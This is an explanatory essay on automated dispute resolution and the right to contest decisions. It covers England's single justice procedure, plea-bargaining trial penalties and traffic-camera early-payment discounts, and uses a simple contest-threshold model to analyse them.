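# Opt-in automated resolution and the right to contest decisions

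## How automated resolution works and when contesting is worth it

Automated resolution means settling a case by software, or by a form with a preset outcome, without a person judging it. Courts, public agencies and companies use it for large numbers of small matters such as speeding, fare evasion, benefit claims and disputes between online buyers and sellers. Besides this automated track there is usually a human track, where a person with the power to change the outcome looks at the case. People contest a decision by taking the human track, through an objection, appeal or trial.

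The human track tends to be slower and more expensive, and institutions often charge less to people who don't use it. Plea bargaining in criminal courts has long worked in a similar way, with defendants pleading guilty in return for lighter sentences. The law protects the right to contest unevenly. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) grants it only against decisions based solely on automated processing and, according to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), gives little detail about it. Lawyers are still proposing guarantees to accompany such a right, as Kaminski and Urban (2021) did for the United States in *The Right to Contest AI*.

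Because a right on paper can be hard to use, the literature uses "contestability" to mean how far people can in practice understand a decision that affects them, challenge it and get it corrected. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines the term more narrowly, as giving people information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. The paper assumes for simplicity that a machine decides alone. When an official decides with the help of a machine's recommendation, the person also has to find out how the official weighed it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) offers a more practical test of whether the person can see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial second look, and receive an explanation and remedy that make sense.

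### One case from start to finish

When a ticket inspector in England finds a passenger with the wrong ticket, the train company may prosecute under the single justice procedure, which Parliament introduced in 2015 for minor offences that carry no prison sentence. In *Industrial-scale prosecution?*, a report for the charity Transform Justice, Gibbs (2025) counted 780,383 cases under the procedure in 2024, the majority of all criminal prosecutions in England and Wales.

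The inspector takes the passenger's details, and the company's enforcement department or a contractor decides whether to prosecute. Gibbs found that in many cases no person reviews that decision or asks whether a prosecution would serve the public interest. Software can also generate the accusation. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes American programs that identified parents believed to owe child support and instructed state agencies to start collection proceedings against them.

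The notice comes by ordinary post, often weeks or months after the journey. The prosecutor must prove that it was sent, but not that it arrived. The passenger has three weeks to answer and gets no reminder. Software can easily fill in and send these notices, but if it has the wrong address, it will keep using it.

Defendants who receive the notice can plead guilty, online or on paper, and have a magistrate deal with the case without a hearing. The British government has legislated for a faster version, automatic online conviction, and in 2024 drafted regulations to open it to people caught travelling without a train or tram ticket or fishing without a rod licence. Under the plan in the Ministry of Justice's *Fact sheet online convictions*, the prosecutor marks the case as suitable, and the defendant logs on, indicates a guilty plea and answers questions. Depending on the answers, the system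 offers an immediate conviction with a predetermined penalty.

The passenger can accept, contest or do nothing. Doing nothing triggers the default outcome, which under the single justice procedure is nearly always a conviction. Defendants enter no plea in 73% of cases.

If a passenger pleads guilty or doesn't respond, one magistrate, with a legal adviser, decides the case on the papers in a closed court, working through a spreadsheet of up to a hundred cases a day. A hundred cases in eight hours leaves less than five minutes for each. On the online route, no magistrate would review the case at all. A passenger who pleads not guilty gets a court date and can argue the case to someone who has to listen. Gibbs describes how Sarah Hodgson fought a fare-evasion charge in 2022 by arguing that the prosecution had the law wrong. The magistrates asked the prosecutor's representative, who admitted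 she was no expert in railway law, whether she really meant to go to trial. The prosecutor dropped the case.

Software has begun to be used at this last stage too. The American Arbitration Association, which administers private dispute settlement, has built an AI Arbitrator for cases argued entirely on documents. According to its *AI Arbitrator* page, the system summarises the submissions, the parties check the summaries, and a human arbitrator evaluates the analysis and issues the award.

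### Opt-in, opt-out and compulsory automation

The AI Arbitrator is opt-in. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator*, a law firm's guide, stresses that a case proceeds in the traditional way unless the parties actively choose the automated route. Automatic online conviction is also opt-in. The defendant must plead guilty, claim no mitigating circumstances and choose the automated process. Requiring people to opt in can leave a system with almost no users. According to Quinn Emanuel's *What Is the AI Arbitrator?* (2026), the AI Arbitrator had not produced an award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to it.

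Under opt-out, the automated track applies unless the person refuses. The single justice procedure is similar, though not fully automated, since a magistrate decides each case. The magistrate does so on written evidence, without a hearing, unless the defendant pleads not guilty or asks for a hearing, and most defendants do neither. Defendants who don't respond therefore stay in the procedure, whereas an opt-in scheme would leave them out.

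Under compulsory automation, people cannot choose between an automated and a human track at the start. Citron's main examples are American benefit systems that cut people off from food stamps or Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, often without a human decision. Claimants reach a person only by asking for a hearing. The way a scheme enrols people is therefore a poor guide to whether they can reach a human, which also depends on what happens to their right to contest later.

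### Three ways of losing the right to contest

People can formally waive the right to contest, either by agreeing to give it up or by doing something the law treats as agreement. Under the rules on automatic online conviction in *Part I Criminal Jurisdiction and Procedure* (2023) of the Magistrates' Courts Act 1980, a defendant pleads guilty and agrees to both the conviction and the penalty in a single electronic notification. The Act also treats a notification that purports to come from the defendant as the defendant's own. This matters because, as Gibbs points out, nobody verifies identity on the existing single justice form, and anyone who picks up the envelope can enter a plea by ticking a box. However, the government's plan includes a cooling-off period in which defendants can withdraw.

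A waiver also depends on what the person knew when making it. For more than two years, Transport for London told passengers on its website that all its ticketing offences were "strict liability", which means that intention is irrelevant. This was wrong for bus fares, where a reasonable excuse is a defence. An unknown number of passengers may have pleaded guilty despite having a good defence.

Far more people lose the right by letting the deadline pass, after which the decision stands. Gibbs quotes a case from the rail regulator's review in which a passenger successfully appealed a penalty fare, then learned four years later, from a criminal records check for a job, that they had been convicted of the same fare evasion. The court's figures don't distinguish that passenger from one who read the notice, agreed with it and didn't bother to reply. A low contest rate (the share of decisions that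 people contest) is therefore weak evidence that people accept the decisions.

A person can also use the right in full and get nothing from it, because the reviewer defers to the original decision. Citron argued that hearing officers tend to presume that a computer is right, and that claimants have little to say against a decision when the notice fails to explain it. An expert witness could rebut the presumption, but American courts decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing its cost against its benefit, and Citron expected them to refuse such an expensive addition. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* adds that, over time, empty appeals teach the public to see process as a performance. When a review changes nothing, however, the first decision may have been correct. The overturn rate, the share of contested decisions that reviewers change, cannot alone distinguish deference from correct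 first decisions.

### Why institutions automate, and why many people are glad of it

Courts are under pressure. At the end of March 2026, the Crown Court, which tries serious crime in England and Wales, had 80,061 open cases, 5% more than a year earlier, according to the Bar Council's *New court stats cast serious doubts over plans to cut jury trials* (2026). The magistrates' courts had 370,722, the most since the series began in 2019, according to Solicitor News's *Court delays persist despite rise in crown court disposals, new statistics reveal* (2026). The backlogs grew because more cases came in than the courts finished throughout 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026).

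Taking routine cases out of hearings frees people to work on other cases. The courts service, HMCTS, argued in *Explaining the single justice procedure in the magistrates court* (2021) that prosecutors no longer have to attend for cases that magistrates read on paper, so the Crown Prosecution Service can concentrate on serious ones. The Ministry of Justice's *Impact assessment online convictions* makes the same argument about magistrates' time and court space. Gibbs, a severe critic, accepts that the single justice procedure is far quicker and cheaper. Cases take weeks instead of months, and she estimates that prosecuting in open court really costs at least ten times as much. Agencies outside the courts also save on staff. Citron reports that Florida cut the workforce of its children and families department by 43% after automating benefits.

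Consistency may be the better argument for automation. Gibbs found that in one week of single justice cases, one person paid a £393 surcharge for speeding while another, convicted of keeping an unlicensed vehicle, paid none, and differences in income cannot account for all of the spread. A preset penalty would end that variation. Software may also follow rules more steadily than people do. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* recounts an April 2026 lecture in which the law professor Eric Posner described experiments on deciding which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made errors, while AI models applied the rules identically and without mistakes. Posner also saw a possible weakness, because the sympathy that moved human judges at the margin did not affect the models. In fare cases, for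 example, a perfectly consistent system would convict a passenger who faced prosecution for choosing a 16-25 railcard discount while holding a 26-30 railcard, even though both cards give the same discount and the company lost nothing. The company dropped that case only after a member of parliament stepped in.

Many people did what the notice alleges and want to pay, avoid a day in court and stop thinking about it. When the government consulted in 2016 on online convictions for people who plead guilty, most respondents agreed, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2024). The 20% who disagreed worried that no judge would be involved and that defendants would lose their day in court. Businesses also want to save time and money. The American Arbitration Association advertises that its AI Arbitrator cuts costs by 35-45% and time by 20-25%, though these are the seller's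 own figures.

### The contest threshold

To work out how strong a case someone needs before contesting makes financial sense, let D be what they pay by accepting at once, and F the full penalty they pay if they contest and lose. Let c be the cost of contesting in fees, lost pay and time, win or lose, and q the chance of success.

Someone who contests spends c for certain and pays F with probability 1 − q, so the average cost is c + (1 − q)F. Accepting costs D. Contesting is cheaper on average when c + (1 − q)F < D, which rearranges to:

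q > 1 − (D − c)/F

The right-hand side, (F − D + c)/F, is the contest threshold, the chance of winning above which contesting costs less on average than accepting. It is the price gap (F − D) plus the cost of contesting (c), as a share of the full penalty (F). The price gap is how much higher the penalty is after contesting and losing than after accepting at once.

| Full penalty (F) | Price of accepting (D) | Cost of contesting (c) | Contest threshold |
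|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | £50 | £0 | 50% |
| £100 | £50 | £20 | 70% |
| £100 | £50 | £50 | 100% |
| £100 | £100 | £20 | 20% |

A £100 penalty might fall to £50 for prompt payment, while contesting it takes £20 worth of time. Someone with a 60% chance of winning would spend £60 on average by contesting, so paying £50 is cheaper even though the penalty is probably wrong. Without the discount, contesting is worth it for anyone with a better than 20% chance of winning. The discount raises that threshold to 70%. If contesting took £50 worth of time, even someone certain to win would save nothing compared with paying the discounted penalty.

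Refunding the £20 to winners would lower the threshold with the discount only from 70% to about 58%.

Legal fees can discourage people from contesting a charge, as a discount for pleading guilty can. Gibbs lists the costs of a conviction for entering the London transport network without a valid ticket as a £200 fine, £6.70 in compensation, £250 in prosecution costs and an £88 surcharge, about £545 in all. Free legal advice is not available for these cases, and one service advertises help with a trial from £495. If a guilty plea leads to the same bill and a passenger who wins cannot recover the fee, hiring that service at £495 saves money on average only if the chance of acquittal is above about 91%.

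### Where the model comes from

The reasoning goes back to *An Economic Analysis of the Courts* (Landes, 1971), which set out to explain why so few criminal cases reach trial. In a 1962 sample of American county courts, 70% of felony defendants pleaded guilty and 19% stood trial. Landes treated the defendant's choice as one between a certain loss and a gamble. A defendant who pleads guilty is left with a known amount of wealth, while one who goes to trial pays for the defence whatever the verdict and is left with less after a conviction than after an acquittal. For a defendant who cares only about the average outcome, the comparison reduces to the inequality above.

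Landes also covers the case in the table's third row. When the extra cost of a trial exceeds the entire penalty offered for a plea, the defendant is better off pleading guilty than being acquitted, whatever the odds of conviction and whatever their attitude to risk. Landes used this to explain why so many people plead guilty to traffic violations instead of spending hours in traffic court.

The preset discount on a form takes no account of the evidence, unlike the bargaining in Landes's model, where the least a prosecutor will accept falls as the case gets weaker. With a £100 penalty and a 20% chance of conviction, the prosecutor can expect £20 from a trial and would settle for that. With a preset discount, a motorist who has a photograph proving the camera wrong gets the same £50 offer as one who has no defence.

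### What the formula leaves out

Comparing average losses ignores risk aversion. Someone who would take a certain £50 loss over even a small chance of losing £120 needs better odds than 70%. Landes's full model accounts for this by replacing money with utility, a measure of how much each outcome matters to the person. *Guilt and Guilty Pleas* models people with different attitudes to risk, who decide whether to commit a crime and then, if charged, whether to accept a plea. Under some conditions in this model, the innocent plead guilty more often than the guilty, who are more willing to risk a trial. *Plea Bargaining Outside the Shadow of Trial* (Bibas, 2004) calls the simple forecast-and-discount account of plea bargaining "oversimplified".

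Lack of cash deters people for a different reason than fear does. Someone with £60 until payday can pay £50 now but not £120 later, so even a 90% chance of winning may not be worth taking. Income also affects the cost c in opposing ways. Landes showed that when the penalty is a fine, wealthier defendants (if neutral about risk) put less into their defence, because their time is worth more and the fine is no bigger. Yet Gibbs cites court service data in which people on lower incomes are less likely to respond to a prosecution at all. For them, c probably includes struggling with a form they cannot follow and spending twenty minutes on hold on a phone contract with few minutes.

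Landes acknowledged that an innocent person may hate to plead guilty. If a false admission feels as bad as losing £20, accepting effectively costs £70, and the threshold in the second row drops from 70% to 50%. Shame at appearing in public adds to c and raises the threshold. Lasting consequences of a conviction lower it, because accepting leads to them as surely as losing does. Some fare convictions, for example, must be declared on a British immigration application. If that harm is worth £100 to someone, it adds £100 to both D and F, and the threshold falls from 70% to 35%. A defendant who doesn't know about the consequence will set the threshold too high.

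The least-known quantity is q, because no published data show what proportion of single justice defendants who plead not guilty go on to win.

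## Plea bargaining: the price of going to trial

Single justice defendants decide whether to contest without knowing their chances of winning. American defendants charged with serious crimes make a similar decision with years in prison at stake, and researchers have studied their choices for decades. In plea bargaining, the price gap is the difference between the sentence offered for a guilty plea and the sentence that would follow a conviction at trial.

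### From charge to conviction

The prosecutor chooses the charge, then offers to drop or reduce charges, or to recommend a lower sentence, often with a deadline. In a Missouri case that reached the Supreme Court in 2012, a man caught driving with a revoked licence faced up to four years in prison. In a letter, the prosecutor offered him two deals that would expire in six weeks. He could plead guilty to the original charge, with a recommended three-year sentence and ten days in jail, or to a lesser charge, with a recommended 90 days in jail.

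A defendant who accepts a deal pleads guilty in court. In *Brady v. United States* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court described the plea as both an admission and a waiver, because the defendant consents to a conviction without a trial. The waiver must be voluntary, and the defendant must understand the circumstances and likely consequences. In federal courts, the judge therefore questions the defendant in person and cannot enter judgment without finding a factual basis for the plea.

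The questioning can be brief. Brady's judge asked whether he was pleading guilty voluntarily, "without persuasion, coercion of any kind", and Brady replied, "Yes, your Honor." Such questions can reveal that a defendant misunderstands the deal, but they don't test whether the penalty for refusing it was reasonable.

### How much pressure the law allows

Brady was charged with kidnapping under a law that allowed the death penalty only if a jury recommended it. He pleaded guilty after his co-defendant confessed and became available to testify against him. In 1968 the Supreme Court struck down the death penalty clause because it penalised people for demanding a jury trial, and Brady argued that the same clause had coerced his plea.

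The Court upheld the plea. It ruled that when a defendant knows the direct consequences of a plea, the plea stands unless it was induced by threats, misrepresentation or improper promises such as bribes. Fear of a heavier sentence after trial is not enough to invalidate it. Defendants also cannot withdraw a plea merely because the prosecution's case turns out to be weaker than they thought. The defendant therefore bears the risk of misjudging the chance of acquittal.

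The Court relied heavily on the fact that Brady had a lawyer. In an earlier case it had treated even a mild promise of leniency as enough to exclude a confession, because the suspect was alone in custody. Brady, by contrast, had competent advice and time to think. The Court added that it would have "serious doubts" about the case if offers of leniency made well-advised defendants substantially more likely to confess falsely. It did not expect that to happen, but cited no measurements.

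Eight years later the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978), allowed much heavier pressure. Paul Hayes faced two to ten years in Kentucky for passing a forged cheque for $88.30. The prosecutor offered to recommend five years, and warned that if Hayes refused, he would also be charged as a habitual criminal. Because Hayes had two earlier felony convictions, that charge carried a mandatory life sentence. He went to trial, lost and received life.

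The Court upheld the sentence by five votes to four. The majority said that bargaining involves no punishment so long as the accused is free to accept or reject the offer, and nobody disputed that the evidence supported the heavier charge. The majority also thought that banning such threats would only lead prosecutors to make them in secret. Justice Blackmun, dissenting, replied that the prosecutor had admitted bringing the new charge solely to discourage Hayes from exercising his right to a trial.

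In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court held that defence lawyers must generally pass on formal plea offers to their clients. Galin Frye was charged with driving with a revoked licence, and his lawyer never told him about the two offers. They expired, and he pleaded guilty without a deal and received three years. Frye himself may not have benefited from the ruling. Police had arrested him again for the same offence two days after the offers expired, so the Missouri courts still had to consider whether the prosecutor or judge would then have abandoned the deal.

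Anthony Cooper's lawyer did tell him about an offer of 51 to 85 months for a shooting, but wrongly advised him that prosecutors could not prove intent to murder because the bullets had hit the victim below the waist. Cooper refused the offer, lost at trial and was sentenced to 185 to 360 months. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's summary of the 2012 ruling, *Lafler v. Cooper*, the state argued that a fair trial had cured the lawyer's mistake. The Court disagreed and required the state to repeat its offer, leaving the trial judge to decide what to do if Cooper accepted.

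These two rulings help defendants who miss a discount because of their lawyers. They don't limit how large the discount can be.

### How few defendants go to trial

In the year to September 2025, American federal courts sentenced 66,662 people for felonies and the more serious misdemeanours. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime* shows that 65,099 of them (97.7%) had pleaded guilty and 1,563 (2.3%) had gone to trial. In fiscal year 1998, 6.4% had gone to trial, according to *Guilty Pleas and Trials in Each Primary Offense Category*. The number sentenced after trial more than halved between 1998 and 2025, although the total number sentenced rose by about a third.

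Immigration cases lower the overall trial share, as they made up more than a third of the 2025 total and only 75 of them went to trial. Without them, the share rises to 3.6%. By contrast, a quarter of murder cases went to trial. These figures cover only people who were sentenced, so they leave out anyone a jury acquitted.

### Measuring the trial penalty

The trial penalty is the extra punishment people receive for being convicted at trial instead of pleading guilty. The simplest measure compares average sentences in the two groups. *The Trial Penalty*, a report by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), which campaigns against the penalty, puts the unadjusted federal ratio at roughly three to one.

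That ratio overstates the effect of choosing a trial, because people who go to trial are more likely to face violence or weapons charges and to have criminal records. Researchers therefore use statistical methods to compare defendants with similar offences and histories. *Plea-Trial Differences in Federal Punishment* (Johnson, 2019) reviews this work and reports that sentences after trial are typically 20% to 60% longer.

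The adjusted figures may be too low because prosecutors often reduce the charge as part of a deal. Someone who pleaded guilty to a minor offence may have committed a more serious one, so comparing that person with someone convicted of the minor offence at trial hides some of the benefit of pleading. One experiment avoided this problem by asking judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers to sentence the same imaginary robber. They gave ten years after a trial and six after a plea.

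The gap can also sound larger or smaller depending on which sentence is the baseline. *Trials and Tribulations*, by Johnson, gives the example of a five-year sentence instead of ten, which is either a 50% discount for pleading guilty or a 100% penalty for going to trial. According to Grunwald's *Distinguishing Plea Discounts and Trial Penalties*, some scholars see such a gap as coercive, others see it as a useful choice, and a third group denies any real distinction between a penalty and a discount. The important question is whether anyone thinks the crime deserves the longer sentence. Justice Kennedy suggested in *Frye* that some long sentences exist largely for bargaining purposes.

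Studies of the trial penalty usually leave out acquittals. That makes sense when comparing the punishments of convicted people, but a defendant deciding whether to go to trial also needs to know the chance of acquittal. In *Is Pleading Really a Bargain?*, Abrams (2011) included acquittals in an analysis of data from Cook County, Illinois, and found that defendants who wanted the shortest average sentence did substantially better by refusing a plea bargain.

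More recent data cast doubt on the usual comparison. In *A (Plea) Offer You Can Refuse*, Abrams, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) collected the initial offers in 23,000 Philadelphia felony cases from 2012 to 2017. Offers that defendants rejected were longer on average than the sentences they eventually received, even among those convicted at trial. Initial offers are only a starting point, and people may be especially likely to reject bad ones. Still, this means that accepted deals are a poor guide to the deals available to people who refused. After accounting for detailed differences between cases, the researchers also found that Black defendants received longer offers, especially if they were held in jail before trial.

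### England's published discount

According to the Sentencing Council (2023), the guideline for England and Wales reduces a sentence by one-third for a guilty plea at the first hearing and by at most a quarter after that, falling to a tenth on the day of trial. The Sentencing Academy's *Sentence Reductions for Guilty Pleas* (2025) explains that an early plea saves work for the police, prosecutors and courts. Judges consider remorse separately, so the reduction mainly rewards defendants for saving this work. However, Solicitors Journal's *Sentencing guidelines updated after consultation* reports a clarification that a guilty plea does not shorten a driving ban.

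In July 2025 the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts, led by the retired judge Sir Brian Leveson, proposed a larger reduction. Russell Webster, who writes about criminal justice, reports that the review recommended up to 40% for a guilty plea at the first opportunity, including in magistrates' courts. In December the government said it would implement some of the review's recommendations, according to the Youth Justice Legal Centre's *Government Responds to Leveson* (2025). The guideline changed on 6 August 2026, but the Sentencing Council's *Miscellaneous amendments consultation 2026* (2026) describes only a technical correction to reflect new limits on magistrates' sentencing powers.

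A larger sentence reduction may not be enough to persuade defendants to plead guilty earlier. Leveson (2026), in *Overview from Sir Brian Leveson*, warned that conditions in the courts weaken the incentive to plead early, even for people prepared to admit guilt, and that some try to delay their trial. The review also proposed testing a later date for the Crown Court hearing at which defendants enter their pleas, to give the two sides more time to talk. The Judiciary of England and Wales rejected the idea in its *Judicial Response to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026), saying it had seen no reliable evidence that delay would produce more guilty pleas.

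### Two years now or ten after trial

Suppose a prosecutor offers two years and a conviction at trial would bring ten. Ignoring the cost of the trial, the contest threshold is 1 − 2/10, so going to trial is better only for a defendant with a more than 80% chance of acquittal. A defendant with a 70% chance would serve three years on average by going to trial, so the two-year offer is better even though a jury would probably acquit.

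The table applies the same calculation to three cases from *Plea Bargaining’s Uncertainty Problem*, to Cooper's case, and to the English reductions. For Cooper, it uses the lower end of each range.

| Case | Sentence on offer | Sentence after trial | Contest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 2 years | 10 years | 80% |
| Weldon Angelos, drugs and guns | 15 years | 55 years | 73% |
| Anthony Cooper, shooting | 51 months | 185 months | 72% |
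| Brian Whitton, arson | 5 years | 15 years | 67% |
| Joseph Tigano, growing marijuana | 10 years | 20 years | 50% |
| English reduction proposed in 2025 | 60% of full sentence | Full sentence | 40% |
| Current English reduction | Two-thirds of full sentence | Full sentence | 33% |

The American figures rely on hindsight, since these defendants had to guess what sentence would follow a trial. The cases also attracted attention because the defendant refused an offer and lost, so they are not typical. Even so, the English system puts much less pressure on defendants with a reasonable defence. Someone with an even chance of acquittal should contest under either English reduction, but not in four of the five American cases above, including the invented one.

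Being jailed before trial can raise the threshold to 100%. If prosecutors offer a jailed defendant immediate release in return for a guilty plea, refusing means more time in jail whatever the verdict, although an acquittal can clear the defendant's name.

### Evidence that innocent people plead guilty

Lucian Dervan and Vanessa Edkins published the best-known experiment in 2013. They invited college students to a supposed study of problem-solving and paired each with someone secretly working for the researchers. On questions the students had to answer alone, the partner asked some of them for help, and those who gave it broke the rules. The other students received no such request and were innocent.

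A researcher then accused both groups of cheating. Students could admit it and lose their compensation for taking part, or take the case to an academic review board. The researcher told them that the board found against 80% to 90% of students. Those who lost there would also have to attend an ethics course, and their faculty adviser would hear about it. Of the 37 guilty students, 33 (89%) accepted the deal, as did 22 of the 39 innocent students (56%).

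The experiment shows that ordinary people will admit to something they did not do when the alternative looks worse, but not that half of innocent defendants plead guilty. The students had little at stake, no lawyer and only a 10% to 20% chance of winning, so accepting was often the sensible choice. Later experiments with similar designs have also produced false admissions, at rates that vary with the set-up. Johnson's review of the federal evidence cites interviews in which some convicted people said they were innocent and had pleaded guilty only to get the large discount, though such claims are hard to check.

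Exonerations provide firmer evidence about individual cases. Johnson cites an analysis of the American National Registry of Exonerations in which 18% of exonerated defendants had pleaded guilty to crimes they did not commit. This percentage is a poor guide to the error rate for guilty pleas. Pleas account for well over 90% of convictions but only 18% of these exonerations. Pleas may be more accurate than trial verdicts, but people who plead guilty also have less chance to uncover an error, because they give up the trial at which it might come out, and someone with a short sentence may be free before a lawyer takes an interest.

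### Whether a plea bargain is a fair contract

Defenders of plea bargaining argue that it gives defendants another option. In 1992 the judge and legal scholar Frank Easterbrook argued that a right people can sell is worth more to them than one they can only use. A defendant who would be convicted anyway can give up the right to a trial in exchange for a shorter sentence. Banning plea bargains would leave that defendant with the longer sentence.

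In the same year Robert Scott and William Stuntz defended plea bargains as contracts. They argued that an unpleasant choice does not by itself make an agreement involuntary, since people often make binding contracts under pressure. But they saw a particular problem for innocent defendants, who cannot easily prove their innocence to a prosecutor because guilty defendants make the same claims. In *Frye*, the Supreme Court quoted their remark that plea bargaining "is the criminal justice system".

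The economists Gene Grossman and Michael Katz had made a different argument in 1983, that the right offer can separate guilty defendants from innocent ones. Suppose that a conviction at trial brings a ten-year sentence, and that the chance of conviction is 80% for a guilty defendant and 30% for an innocent one. The average sentence from going to trial is then eight years for the guilty defendant and three for the innocent one. Only the guilty defendant would accept an offer of five years, but both would accept an offer of two, so a very generous discount fails to separate them.

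Their argument also assumes that guilty and innocent defendants feel similarly about risk. *Guilt and Guilty Pleas*, by Little and Simpson, shows that the sorting can reverse when they don't, or when prosecutors' careers benefit from winning trials. Johnson notes that prosecutors tend to make better offers when their evidence is weak. An innocent defendant facing weak evidence may therefore get the offer that is hardest to refuse.

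In his 1992 reply to the contract argument, Stephen Schulhofer wrote that the lawyers negotiating a plea often have interests of their own. A defence lawyer on a fixed fee earns no more for a long trial than for a quick plea, and a prosecutor may prefer a certain conviction to the sentence the public would want. Schulhofer also argued that the public has its own interest in not convicting innocent people, even when pleading guilty is an innocent defendant's best option. He favoured short trials before a judge instead of plea bargaining.

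Schulhofer's second point is the stronger one against Easterbrook. An innocent person who accepts a two-year sentence to avoid a 30% risk of a ten-year one may well have made the best available choice, but the court has still convicted an innocent person, and the police may have stopped looking for whoever committed the crime. Lawyers' incentives are a more practical problem, which better funding could reduce.

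In 2023, an American Bar Association task force accepted that some difference between sentences after a plea and after a trial is legitimate, but said that the system should eliminate substantial differences because they penalise people for using their right to a trial. The English guideline shows that a legal system can limit the sentence reduction for a guilty plea and still give defendants a reason to plead early.

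### What applies to automated systems

The contest threshold is calculated the same way for a parking fine as for a prison sentence, but the safeguards of plea bargaining are harder to transfer to automated resolution. The Supreme Court accepted heavy pressure to plead guilty in *Brady* and *Bordenkircher* partly because the defendants had lawyers, and most people using an automated track have none. The students in Dervan and Edkins's study, who faced an accusation alone and were offered a quick way out, were closer to someone answering a penalty notice than to a defendant with a lawyer.

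An automated track may also have no judge to ask whether the facts support the plea, as in England's planned online convictions. *Frye* requires a lawyer to tell the client about an offer, but nobody has that duty to a person who relies on the post. If a letter goes missing, that person can lose both the discount and the chance to contest.

Automation with a preset penalty does prevent a prosecutor from singling out someone who refuses a deal and threatening them with a life sentence, as happened to Hayes. The penalties are usually much smaller too, although wrongful ones can fall on far more people.

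A preset offer resembles the one in Grossman and Katz's argument because it does not improve when the evidence is weak. Guilty motorists may take the discount while innocent ones with a strong defence refuse it, if contesting takes little time and effort.

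## Traffic cameras: fixed penalties and early-payment discounts

Traffic penalties are preset offers on a very large scale. London authorities issued 9,462,185 penalty charge notices in the year to March 2025 (Moran, 2025, *Over 9.4m PCNs now issued in London annually*), and owners who pay quickly usually pay half. The notices cover parking, bus lanes and "moving traffic" rules, such as those against making banned turns or stopping in yellow box junctions. Wardens issue most parking tickets, and cameras catch most other violations. Councils in England and Wales have issued more than a million yellow box penalties since 2023 (Eichler, 2026, *One million yellow box fines issued since 2023, research finds*).

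### From photograph to tribunal

A camera on a pole or a bus records a vehicle in a bus lane. Software reads the number plate, and the authority looks up the registered owner. English councils normally have staff check the footage before sending a notice. New York City's transport department says a person reviews every violation its automated cameras record, more than 40,000 a day. The department declined to say how many people do this work, according to Jalopnik's *New York City's $83 Million AI Bus Cameras*. At 30 seconds each, 40,000 reviews would fill about 42 eight-hour shifts a day.

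The camera identifies the vehicle but not the driver, so the law generally makes the owner pay unless they can show, for example, that the car had been stolen or sold. Innocent owners can find it hard to prove their case. London Tribunals' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes people who receive penalties because someone has copied their number plate. Often their only evidence is the reference number of a police report that neither the council nor the tribunal can open.

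Delay also makes a camera penalty harder to contest. A driver who finds a ticket on the windscreen can check the signs on the spot and, as London Tribunals' *ETA Adjudicators' annual report 2016 17* points out, look at the council's photographs online while they still remember the incident clearly. A camera notice arrives later by post, when the driver may no longer remember the journey.

The Royal Borough of Windsor and Maidenhead's *Parking Penalty Discount Pilot* (2016) describes the next steps in England. The owner has 14 days to pay at half price, or 28 days to pay in full. An owner who disagrees sends the council a formal objection. If the council rejects it, the owner has 28 days to appeal to an independent tribunal, where a lawyer decides the case. The appeal is free, but an owner who loses pays the full penalty. Owners who do nothing face a 50% surcharge and then a claim in the county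 court.

England handles speeding differently because it is still a criminal offence there, and an unanswered speeding ticket can lead to the single justice procedure.

### What happens to the discount when someone objects

In England, drivers who get a windscreen ticket can first challenge it informally. If the council rejects the challenge, the driver usually gets another 14 days to pay at half price, according to the Royal Borough of Windsor and Maidenhead. A camera notice sent by post usually has no informal stage, so the owner's first objection is the formal one. Councils have no legal duty to renew the discount after rejecting a formal objection, according to lbbspending (2026), a personal blog about council spending.

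Some councils still offer the early-payment discount after rejecting a motorist's challenge. *To Appeal or Not To Appeal*, a 2016 study by Raine, Snow and Dunstan for the tribunal that covers Wales and England outside London, quotes a rejection letter from one such council. The council offered to settle for £30 within 14 days, but warned the motorist that the tribunal would consider the case at the original £60.

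Renewing the discount helps people who accept the council's answer, but it also brings back the price gap just as they are deciding whether to appeal outside the council. If appealing takes £10 worth of time, the contest threshold for the owner who received that letter is 67%. Without the renewed discount, the owner would have owed £60 whether they paid at once or lost an appeal, and the threshold would have been 17%. People with a reasonable case therefore have more reason to appeal when the council doesn't renew the discount.

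New York does not discount its bus-lane camera tickets for early payment, though it adds a charge for late payment. Someone who contests a first ticket and loses still owes $50. However, paying a wrong ticket can make later tickets more expensive. City of New York's *MTA bus camera violations* lists a fine of $100 for a second offence within 12 months, rising to $250 for the fifth and each one after that. A driver who wrongly receives five tickets in a year and pays them all loses $750.

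France combines a discount with a deposit. A common speeding fine costs €90 if the owner pays promptly, €135 after that and €375 if the owner ignores it. To deny the offence, the owner normally has to deposit €135, and gets the money back after an acquittal. A court that convicts cannot set the fine below the standard amount.

| System | Paying at once | Contesting and losing | Contest threshold if contesting takes no time |
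|---|---|---|---|
| English council outside London, higher rate | £35 | £70 | 50% |
| France, common speeding fine | €90 | €135 or more | At least 33% |
| New York bus camera, first ticket | $50 | $50 | 0% |

The deposit required to contest a fine matters most to people short of cash. A French driver who is almost certain to win must still pay €135 upfront, which is more than the discounted fine.

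### Evidence that the discount changes behaviour

British ministers believed the early-payment discount deterred motorists with legitimate objections from contesting penalties. A parliamentary committee recommended testing a remedy, and the Department for Transport chose Windsor and Maidenhead for a 12-month pilot in 2016. Motorists who lost at the tribunal would get 25% off if they paid within seven days. For a £70 penalty, this cuts the cost of losing to £52.50. Ignoring the value of their time, motorists would then save money on average by contesting if their chance of winning was above 33%, rather than 50%.

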